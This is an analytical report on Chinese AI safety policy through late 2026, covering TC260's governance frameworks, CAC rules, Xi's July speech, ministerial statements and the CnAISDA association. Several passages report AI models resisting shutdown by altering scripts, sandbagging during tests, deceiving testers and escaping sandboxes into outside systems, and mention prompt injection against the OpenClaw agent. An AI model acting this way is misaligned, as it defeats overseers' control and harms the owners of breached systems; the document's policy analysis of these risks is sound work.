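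Sun's statement is a weak sign. In 2023 the government promised a draft law, but three years later Sun promised only faster research. A government white paper on national security had already called for faster AI legislation in May 2025, the same month that the State Council dropped the AI law from its plan. Sun was also speaking to foreigners on behalf of a ministry that does not draft domestic AI rules. The law's return to the State Council's plan with a named drafting body would be much stronger evidence.

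### Loss of control in TC260's three frameworks

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on reform that called for a system to supervise AI safety. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework less than two months later, on 9 September. Work on the framework had probably begun before the Party met, because TC260 had also collected opinions from across the AI industry. When the CAC announced the second version a year later, it described the first as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The first version came eleven months after that initiative.

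In the first version, TC260 described loss of control as a distant possibility. It wrote that no one could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. The second version, in September 2025, added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing these things. It also made "preventing loss of control" part of one of the framework's governing principles.

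The second version also contained countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer found that it proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, called for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and recommended keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. They considered its passage on these weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training gives models knowledge with dangerous uses. Their audience test suggested that the second version was written mainly for people in China.

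The biggest change came in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026. TC260 now describes some of this behaviour as something models have already done. In a section on model defects, it writes that models may take system permissions and outside resources without approval to finish a task, and may even deceive testers, hide what they can do or refuse a user's instructions.

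A box in the same section gives three kinds of incident, which TC260 attributes to reports from the industry:

- After users ordered them to shut down, some models kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better assessment.
- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolated environments and intruded into real outside systems.

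TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests harder to trust. It doesn't name any of the models, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials had recent evidence that the problem was not limited to American models.

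TC260 writes in the preface that AI has begun to show signs of "recursive" improvement (自我递归提升), in which models help to improve themselves and each advance helps produce the next. It adds that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of development will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. The wording is cautious, and the sentence doesn't name anyone who has to act. Elsewhere the framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risks.

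These passages are less central to the document than they seem in isolation. Its opening principle makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). TC260's list of risks includes illegal output, biased algorithms and foreign export controls as well as deception, consistent with the broad meaning of *anquan*. But TC260 could easily have left self-improvement and resistance to shutdown out of a text meant only to control content or complain about Washington. Their inclusion is good evidence that some of the experts around the CAC worry about these risks.

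No one can be punished for ignoring any of the three frameworks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the latest version to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Wen made the comparison in a state television interview, which a Hangzhou news site reprinted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Firms that follow the framework may also win customers' trust. A company that wants a good relationship with the CAC has reason to follow it, but that pressure exists only where the CAC chooses to apply it.

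### Guidelines for emergencies and AI agents

Two sets of guidelines put parts of the frameworks into more practical terms. The first, which TC260 issued on 22 September 2025 for companies that provide AI services, deals with emergencies. Xi had called for an AI emergency response system at the Politburo's study session that April.

The guidelines sort incidents into four levels by severity, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business losses and the harm to society. Large-scale spread of false information by AI that threatens national security would be at the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be at the second. The guidelines tell companies to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators. In a serious case, a company might suspend the service or retrain the model.

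The guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems. Concordia AI found no reference in them to loss of control, although TC260 had published the second framework only a week earlier. A company that had prepared for the incidents they cover would still be somewhat better prepared for a model that escaped its controls, since it would already have a response team and a way to reach the regulator. The guidelines have no penalties of their own.

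The other set deals with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Chinese regulators became alarmed about them early in 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly in China. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions were insecure. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and posts about it drew more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

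In May, about three months after the first warning, the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on agents. The guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities.

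The Straits Times describes this as a step from principles towards "more specific rules". The guidelines are more specific, and they come from the regulator itself, not only from its standards committee. But they are still guidelines, so to punish a developer whose agent escaped its control, officials would have to show a breach of some other law, such as a leak of personal data. If the escape caused no harm, they might have nothing to enforce, even though it might be the most useful warning of a worse one.

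The timing suggests that OpenClaw, a visible product, did more to bring about the joint guidelines than any statement on loss of control. The first framework raised that danger in September 2024, twenty months before the guidelines appeared. Most early warnings about OpenClaw concerned hackers, bad plug-ins and leaked data, which Chinese cybersecurity agencies already knew how to handle.

### Binding rules on content, labelling and companions

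China has moved faster and more forcefully on what AI systems show the public. Sheehan points out in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the CAC has led the drafting and enforcement of the country's binding AI rules.

| Subject | Draft published | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months |
| Synthetic media, including deepfakes | January 2022 | January 2023 | 12 months |
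| Generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |

This system regulated political content from the start. The rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the state. They took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials could act so quickly partly because they already had laws against such content, an agency to enforce them and a register of algorithms.

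Regulators can enforce the rules by punishing providers under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, order the provider to correct the problem or suspend the service. But the CAC softened the rules before issuing them by removing fines of up to 100,000 yuan, which the draft had allowed for violations that no other law covered.

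The labelling rules require companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. A mandatory national standard sets the technical details.

The CAC also published draft rules in December 2025 for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a person and form an emotional bond with the user. The draft would make providers remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a staff member take over if a user threatened suicide. By July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment counted strict rules on companions among Chinese regulators' achievements. The rules show that the CAC can regulate a danger that has little to do with politics when it sees people being harmed. They also partly contradict Geopolitechs, which had argued in September 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and was using TC260's frameworks to stay influential.

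These regulations mainly cover services for the public. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including Zhou, Zhang and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in the journal *Science* that China exempts scientific research on AI and the open release of models, which leaves room for innovation. The research exemption matters for loss of control because the escapes that TC260 describes in its latest framework happened while developers or outside experts were testing the models. A Chinese company whose unreleased model escaped during testing would be largely outside the rules on generative AI, unless the model damaged someone else's systems.

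### Why CAICT ranked loss of control low

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a report that helps explain the difference in speed. Its four authors worked for CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an AI industry alliance, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind it.

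Using this method, CAICT gave a "medium-low" priority to loss of control over a self-aware artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities. It accepted that the harm would be very severe, but thought such an event unlikely in the near term and the necessary technology immature. It ranked data leaks by chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium, because they were likely and the technology was already in use, even though each leak would do less damage. CAICT still recommended monitoring the risk of loss of control over the long term and preparing technical defences.

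The ranking is unusually useful evidence because CAICT had to choose which risks to put ahead of loss of control, whereas an unranked list of thirty risks can include it without indicating its priority. CAICT also said openly in the report that Chinese testing concentrates on compliance with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign tests focus more on extreme risks.

However, the method gives low priority to dangers that are severe but not yet likely, which encourages officials to wait until the technology matures. For most risks this does little harm, since regulators can learn from the first accidents. But with loss of control they might not get a second chance, and the rules and tests would take years to develop. CAICT's call for long-term preparation answers this objection only if someone funds the work.

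The ranking may also be out of date. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, though its tests for the first half of the year did not cover all the new categories. By September TC260 was reporting that models had resisted shutdown and escaped from test environments. Those incidents show that a model can evade control without being self-aware or generally intelligent. They don't disprove CAICT's view that self-aware AGI is unlikely to be near, but tying the risk to AGI probably made it look more remote than it was.

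A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly said that before the spring of 2026, AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". This would explain why the frameworks treat the danger as more serious each year while the binding rules still address more familiar problems.

### Whether guidance becomes binding faster in China

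Sheehan and Singer compared the second framework with the AI risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary. They predicted that China would turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools "much faster". As evidence, they cited the draft plan of standards and the labelling rules that followed the first framework.

Labelling is a poor test of this claim because the labelling rules came from the same policy as TC260's first framework, not from the framework itself. The CAC published its draft rules on 14 September 2024, five days after TC260 released the framework, so officials must have been writing both at the same time. The earlier rules on synthetic media already required some labels.

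The standards for generative AI support the claim better. In April 2025 the national standards authority finalised three of them, covering the security of services, training data and data labelling. They took effect that November. All three are officially "recommended", but Concordia AI explains that companies have to follow them in practice, because they must submit their lists of forbidden keywords and their test questions when they register a service. A company that ignored the standards could therefore fail to get its product approved, even though no new law had made them compulsory.

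But the same standards also show that a severe risk mentioned in early guidance may not make it into the final requirements. An early technical document that led to the standard on services mentioned models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help to make malware and biological or chemical weapons. The drafters removed these risks from the draft national standard, and the final version did not restore them, though it kept the detailed requirements on content. The drafters may have thought the tests for severe risks too immature to impose on companies, which would fit CAICT's reasoning, or companies may have objected.

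TC260 has been quick to start later work on standards but slower to finish it. Its January 2025 plan included frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Ten days after the second framework came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. In March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who said at the first meeting that the group should anticipate frontier risks. In April, the grading of risks was still on TC260's list of priorities for the year, along with the safety of agents, safeguards for models and AI companions. The list did not name loss of control, though work on agents could cover part of it. Seven months after publishing the second framework, TC260 had not yet updated its standards plan to match it.

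The claim therefore holds for content, where the CAC has clear powers and can block a product's launch, but not yet for the dangers that most concern foreign governments. Two years after TC260 first wrote about loss of control, none of the binding rules on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI or labelling required developers to test for it.

Comparing how fast guidance becomes binding is also somewhat unfair to other countries, because a legislature can pass an AI law without issuing guidance first. It would be more useful to compare when each country first required developers to test for a particular danger, and what happened to developers who didn't. For China, the next document to check is the working group's revised plan of standards. If the plan includes a mandatory standard on deception or resistance to shutdown, and the CAC requires models to pass the tests before release, the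 passages in the third framework will have been an early sign of binding rules.

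## Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech and the official statements of September 2026

Xi raised loss of control in a public speech on AI in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, almost two years after TC260 began writing about it. Officials and newspapers quoted him for months afterwards. In mid-September, American executives called for slower AI development. Within a day of each other, one Chinese ministry warned of AI's dangers and another dismissed the American proposal. Most of these statements are available in full, so an analyst can compare their rank, wording and audience closely.

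### What Xi said about risk

The second of Xi's four proposals was about risk. In the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he asked countries to take the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously. He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". In the same paragraph, he criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far or put their own security above that of others.

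Xi addressed loss of control in a single sentence near the end of the speech. In the Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The official English version has only "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", so English readers miss the link he made between the pace of AI and the pace of safeguards. He did not suggest slowing AI down, and elsewhere in the speech he compared it to a fine horse that should gallop both quickly and steadily.

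China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs left this sentence out of its English summary of the speech, though it kept the line about human control. The omission probably means little, because the ministry also cut the reference to the horse and a line calling AI a "trusted tool", and a provincial government website published the full English text the same day. But a foreign journalist who read only the summary would have missed the phrase that most interested specialists.

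Xi was much more specific about foreign aid than about safety. He promised that over five years developing countries would get 5,000 training places, AI centres for six regional groups and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He named no institution, budget or deadline in the passages on risk, so they contain little that anyone could check later.

### What was new since the Politburo sessions

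Much of the proposal on risk repeated earlier statements. Xi had told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and had called for the same monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's forum on that session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented. They also found it unusual for a text at this level to devote a whole paragraph to safety, but noted that Xi gave no concrete example of a risk. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed over the years, given how far the technology had advanced. The demand for human control had also appeared in Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

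Loss of control was the newer element of the speech. Xi had raised it at a Politburo session in January 2026, but Rebecca Arcesati explains in DigiChina's forum on the July speech that he was then discussing future technologies in general. Arcesati knows of no occasion before July when he applied it specifically to AI. In six months the phrase had moved from a closed meeting, known to outsiders only through a summary, to a public speech by the country's highest-ranking speaker. An analyst comparing set phrases should count that as a real rise in the phrase's official status.

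The meaning of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) is harder to establish. Arcesati thought the distinction might show that Xi was worried about flaws in model design, and so about unpredictable AI behaviour. Two days after the speech, however, Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) gave technical ethics, data security and regulation as examples of these risks. A *People's Daily* article of 1 December, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang, 2026), treated hallucinations, misused data and deepfakes as risks that are inherent or come from applications. Zhang, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, counted the harm that loss of control might do to public safety as a secondary risk. TC260's third framework, by contrast, had covered resistance to shutdown under model defects. Official writers evidently had no agreed definition, so the phrase alone can't show which dangers Xi had in mind.

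### What four specialists expected

Four specialists in DigiChina's forum differed in what they took from the speech and in what they expected to follow.

Arcesati doubted that Chinese leaders shared the main worry of AI safety researchers abroad, that a system might pursue goals its developers never intended. An essay in the Party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Arcesati suggested watching for either faster technical research on safety or tighter regulation of the industry, but did not predict an outcome.

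Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China made the firmest prediction, that regulation would become stricter, most likely starting with more pre-release testing of what models can do and tighter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Schaefer also thought Xi was not yet ready to give up open-source AI, because its popularity abroad could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

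Xiaomeng Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Leaders had tended to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing, but Xi gave it a prominent place. He had also discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu left open whether the motive was strategic or opportunistic, and thought the change might make safety easier to discuss internationally, including in talks with the United States.

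Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, considered the speech mainly an appeal to developing countries. Costigan predicted that China's promises of equality and respect for other cultures would run into "severe obstacles" because Beijing would put its political preferences first. For example, Taiwan is building a language model on its own data to depend less on Chinese models, and Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

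Schaefer's prediction about testing had not come true by early December, since China's binding rules still did not require developers to test for loss of control. TC260's third framework wasn't binding. It also wasn't clearly a response to Xi, because TC260 had released a version every September since 2024.

It may be too early to judge, because the CAC has taken four to twelve months to turn a draft into a rule in force, and fewer than five months had passed since the speech. But the April 2025 session is a reason for caution. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought Xi's instructions at that session signalled "imminent regulatory action". TC260 issued guidelines on AI emergencies five months later, but they were voluntary and did not mention loss of control. Schaefer may likewise be right about the direction but too optimistic about how soon, or how firmly, regulators will act.

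The prediction about releases is harder to score. When Schaefer wrote, the media had already reported that China might restrict access to its open-source models. Arcesati pointed out that Beijing could do this to stop technology leaking abroad, in which case new limits would not show that it feared unsafe models.

Lu's expectation has held up so far, since AI was on the agenda of the autumn summits between Xi and President Trump. But it was a modest expectation, because the two countries were already preparing a dialogue on AI when Xi spoke. Arcesati's question is still open, because officials' calls for both research and regulation that autumn are not evidence that either had sped up.

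In September, the minister of state security listed threats to the political system first among AI's risks, which gives some support to Costigan's doubts about Beijing's political priorities. There is less evidence on how other countries responded. China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference, and Schaefer wanted to see a wider range of members before taking it seriously. The Straits Times has since reported that Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc.

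### How Xi's wording spread

*People's Daily* used some of the speech's language before Xi spoke. On 14 July Huan Yu Ping (2026), a pen name the newspaper uses for commentary on world affairs, urged countries to join hands to build a "fair and reasonable" system of global AI governance. Three days later Xi used almost the same words in the title of his speech. The columnist may have known what Xi would say, or both texts may have drawn on an existing formula. Either way, the column and the speech are not independent evidence.

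People's Daily's June article *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) is a useful baseline. It also discussed AI and national security, and supported its argument with an older instruction from Xi to study and prevent AI's "potential risks". Zhang's article of 1 December, which ran in the same column, also began with Xi but quoted the July speech on inherent and secondary risks and on human control. A count of references to human control would show an increase after July, but the newspaper had already been publishing on AI's dangers, and part of the increase would only reflect that writers had a newer quotation to use.

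Writers also used different parts of the speech for different purposes. In August, People's Daily's *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (2026) began with the horse metaphor. Xue and Chen's *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (2026), from the same month, used the speech to introduce an argument about China's role abroad. In September, People's Daily's *加强人工智能同保障和改善民生深度结合* (2026) paired a quotation from Xi on promoting innovation and industry with a 2018 remark about using AI to improve people's lives. On 4 November, People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), an article on cybersecurity, opened with Xi's questions about living with thinking machines.

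A press release for foreign readers, Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), opened with the same questions in English and did not at first say whose they were. In September, Nanfang Daily's *智能时代更须筑牢网络安全防线* (2026) repeated them without naming Xi. A reader who didn't know the speech could have thought several publications had arrived at the same concerns separately.

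As with other set phrases, this repetition adds very little evidence about future policy, because state newspapers were almost certain to quote Xi whether or not new rules were coming.

The writers' own additions are more revealing, because they had more choice about them. On 7 September, People's Daily's *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026) repeated Xi's call for better measures against loss of control. Its writer, Gu Yekai, then wrote that AI has no consciousness and that whether it does good or harm depends on the people using it. Gu warned that a horse without reins could escape its rider, but the specific dangers Gu listed were bias, fakery and abuse. Gu also cautioned against excessive restrictions, which suggests that not everyone took Xi's speech as a call for much stricter regulation.

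The Nanfang Daily article listed technology getting out of control first among the new risks, but its examples were cyberattacks, leaked data, weak content filters and false or vulgar posts. Legal Daily's *全民合力守护智能时代网络安全* (2026) came closer to what worries AI safety researchers. It described an American safety test in July in which agents broke out of a sealed environment, stole data, deceived human reviewers and erased their tracks. Yet its author, Xie Yongjiang, was mainly concerned about people exploiting such agents maliciously.

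In all three articles, people are the main source of danger, whether as attackers, careless users or producers of harmful content. Xi's phrase had spread, but in these texts it often referred to problems that Chinese regulators already handled, which partly supports Arcesati's doubts. However, these writers rank far below Xi, and in the same month TC260 was describing models that acted on their own.

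Zhang's article is the most detailed of the later texts. Zhang wanted safety requirements to cover a model from development to retirement, with close monitoring, audit records and a human backstop for high-risk systems. Zhang also called for stronger monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which Xi had asked the Politburo for nineteen months earlier. Because it is a signed article by a provincial academic, it is not an authoritative statement and does not order officials to do anything. But it is some evidence that a writer in the Party's own newspaper still thought monitoring, early warning and emergency response needed work.

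### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine on 13 September. The ministry deals with foreign spies and threats to the political system. A minister is on the third rung of Godwin and Miller's ladder, well above the newspaper contributors. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site JRJ, reproduces what Chen wrote about each of six risks.

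| Risk | Chen's examples | Main source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts spreading political rumours | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber making it easier to find software flaws | Countries and organisations with strong models |
| Espionage and leaks | Chinese users putting sensitive data into foreign AI products; insecure agents such as OpenClaw | Foreign intelligence services and careless users |
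| Unequal access to technology | Export controls, monopolised standards and closed models | Countries that lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions | Flawed systems and outdated laws |
| Warfare | AI that identifies targets and supports decisions in the war with Iran | Armed forces |

Autonomous loss of control is not among them. Chen came closest to it when he described fully automated cyberattacks and agents whose permissions an outsider could take over, but in both cases a person or a state is responsible for the harm.

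The omission is a little surprising, because ministers usually repeat what Xi has recently said. According to Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), Chen did open by quoting Xi, but chose an instruction to promote AI, improve its regulation and keep "the initiative" in developing and governing it. Still, a security minister would probably concentrate on spies, subversion and foreign technology whether or not the leadership feared loss of control. The day after the CAC's magazine published Chen's article, TC260, which the CAC guides, described models resisting shutdown and escaping from tests. The two lists probably differ because each body has different responsibilities, and an analyst should not treat Chen's as the leadership's complete view.

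Some of Chen's remedies would still matter for loss of control. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on laws covering AI research as well as its use. Such a law could close the gap left by the research exemption in China's current rules. It could also give his ministry a larger role, which is another reason for him to propose it.

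China Daily's English summary covers the same subjects as the Chinese essay but names neither the two American models nor the war with Iran. These cuts make the text less openly critical of the United States, probably because the two versions have different readers. The summary is also much shorter than the essay, so an editor may only have been saving space. Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, gave the two models as its main example of what Chen feared.

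### The replies to the call for a slowdown

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Chen's essay came out the next day, but it was probably not a reply. The CAC's magazine more likely published a long essay by a minister then because national cybersecurity week, which had AI as its theme, began on 14 September.

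The foreign ministry replied at a regular press briefing on Monday. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development. Xinhua linked the remarks to the executives' appeal, though Guo named no company in the words it quoted.

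Global Times was harsher. It called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. A few days later, Global Times reported that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China.

| | Chen's essay | Guo's reply | Global Times commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Ministry of State Security, writing in the CAC's magazine | Foreign ministry | State newspaper |
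| Rank | Minister, third rung | Press briefing, lowest rung for official protests | Outside the ranking |
| Main audience | Chinese officials and companies | Foreign governments and journalists | Readers at home and abroad |
| Subject | AI's risks to national security | American calls for a slowdown | Anthropic's call for a slowdown |
| Probable purpose | Urge officials to build stronger controls | Reject American leadership without a formal protest | Discredit the proposal and its motives |

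Beijing objected through a low-ranking channel. It issued no foreign ministry statement or *People's Daily* editorial, perhaps because the proposal came from companies rather than the American government. President Trump had dismissed the warnings, so Beijing had no official American policy to protest. Guo's reply is good evidence that Beijing disliked the proposal, but it commits China to very little if Washington later makes a different one.

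### Whether the statements contradict each other

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) treated the September statements as a single position, in which Beijing both warned that AI threatened China's stability and dismissed the American calls to slow down.

The texts mostly fit that reading. Chen described serious dangers and opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers" in the same essay. Xi had likewise both warned about loss of control and complained about countries that misuse the idea of national security. Guo said nothing about how dangerous AI is, and neither Chen nor Guo asked Chinese companies to slow down.

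Guo's remarks are harder to reconcile with Xi's speech. Anthropic researchers had warned that powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. If Guo meant that any such warning was fear-mongering, he came close to criticising a concern Xi had raised two months earlier. He was more likely objecting to the proposed slowdown, or to who was proposing it, because Xinhua presented his remarks as a response to the call for one.

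Xi's sentence about speed removes the apparent contradiction, because it allows AI to advance quickly as long as safeguards keep up. But Chen wrote that laws, ethical principles and governance frequently lagged behind the technology. The American executives' answer was to slow the technology down, while Chen wanted to speed up legislation and monitoring, which would work only if China could catch up before a serious accident. Beijing's position therefore depends on an optimistic view of what regulators can do.

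The September texts don't show whether Beijing objects to any slowdown or only to one that Americans lead. In February, state media published an argument for caution. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the words "Better slow than sorry". The interview followed an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its publication suggests that slowing down was not a forbidden subject. But an interview with a scientist is not government policy, and a ban on superintelligence would be narrower than a general slowdown.

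But Xi's instruction to keep the initiative in AI would give officials a reason to resist delay no matter who proposed it. Xi was also promoting open-source AI to the BRICS group of large emerging economies on the day Chen's essay appeared, according to a Caixin headline. A clearer test would be whether Chinese regulators ever told a domestic laboratory to hold back a model until it had passed tests for loss of control. They could do that without accepting American leadership, so if they refused, it would be harder to explain their refusal by national pride.

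## Scientists' warnings and the association that speaks for China abroad

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned foreign executives and politicians about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, eighteen months before Xi spoke in Shanghai about loss of control of AI. Three weeks after Ding's speech, Chinese research institutions launched CnAISDA in Paris, the association that represents China in talks on AI safety. The speech and the launch were both aimed mainly at foreigners, so by the audience test they are weak evidence of coming policy. But some of the association's scientists had given similar warnings for years, including in China.

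### What Ding said in Davos

In his prepared speech on 21 January 2025, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism*, Ding (2025) presented AI as an opportunity and complained that the gap between rich and poor countries was widening. He gave his warning about AI only afterwards, when he answered a question.

*Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, is the official account of Ding's remarks. He compares AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not dare accelerate without knowing the brakes worked. He warns that "disorderly competition" between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He wants the United Nations to lead in writing rules, as it has on nuclear safety and biosecurity. MIRI quotes the harsher phrase "reckless competition" from a video, but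 the official wording is the better guide to what Beijing wanted on record.

Ding sits on the Politburo's Standing Committee, so his answer carries a lot of authority. But the danger he described was rivalry between countries, not anything AI might do by itself. The United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips, so China had reason to call for less competition whether or not it feared the technology. Ding also said China's regulation was robust, which suggests he was not preparing people in China for new rules.

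### How the association came about

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest history of CnAISDA and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. In its account, well-connected experts pushed for the association and the government came to support it.

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and some of the Chinese experts who worked with foreign colleagues wanted China to have one too. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. In July the Party called for AI safety supervision, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become China's institute. In September Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development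 and Safety Research Network", which is exactly what CnAISDA's Chinese name means.

China had a practical reason to settle the matter. It was not among the ten founding members when the network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, although some Chinese experts attended sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) concluded that China was left out at least partly because it had no institute.

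CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit. Its eight members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT, and an industrial research centre under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues were surprised by the last member because it had done little on AI, and suggested it might be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

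The British institute began as a new government body with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Like its American counterpart, it tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. CnAISDA is a coalition whose members keep their own jobs, and it uses Tsinghua's address and phone number. Forming a coalition spared the government from choosing between rival institutions. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing bodies. In October 2025 the same three researchers reported in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website.

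The association presents itself a little differently in English and Chinese. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. In English, the initiative it presented in Paris proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes only early warning of such systems (进行预警). Setting thresholds is a firmer proposal because someone would have to decide how much danger is too much. But the Chinese text also mentions existential risk, so the association did not hide that concern from readers in China.

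### What it has done since

CnAISDA's largest public event so far was a session at the World AI Conference in July 2025, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the state planning commission, said there that institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* records this as the first time an official had publicly confirmed the government's support. The association also released an updated version of the companies' voluntary safety pledge at the session.

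A year later it held a closed-door evening meeting at the same conference for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Speakers discussed how to test models and how to get countries to recognise each other's safety standards, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Tsinghua called the association a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, and did not mention any power to inspect a model or delay its release.

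The association's members do the technical work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published tests of 18 models for dangers such as deception and self-replication. CAICT runs its own safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for the latest round.

Beijing now has another new body for AI diplomacy besides CnAISDA. The World AI Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 member countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Its members are governments, so it will probably take over much of the formal diplomacy and leave CnAISDA to deal with scientists and foreign safety institutes.

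### What the scientists say at home and abroad

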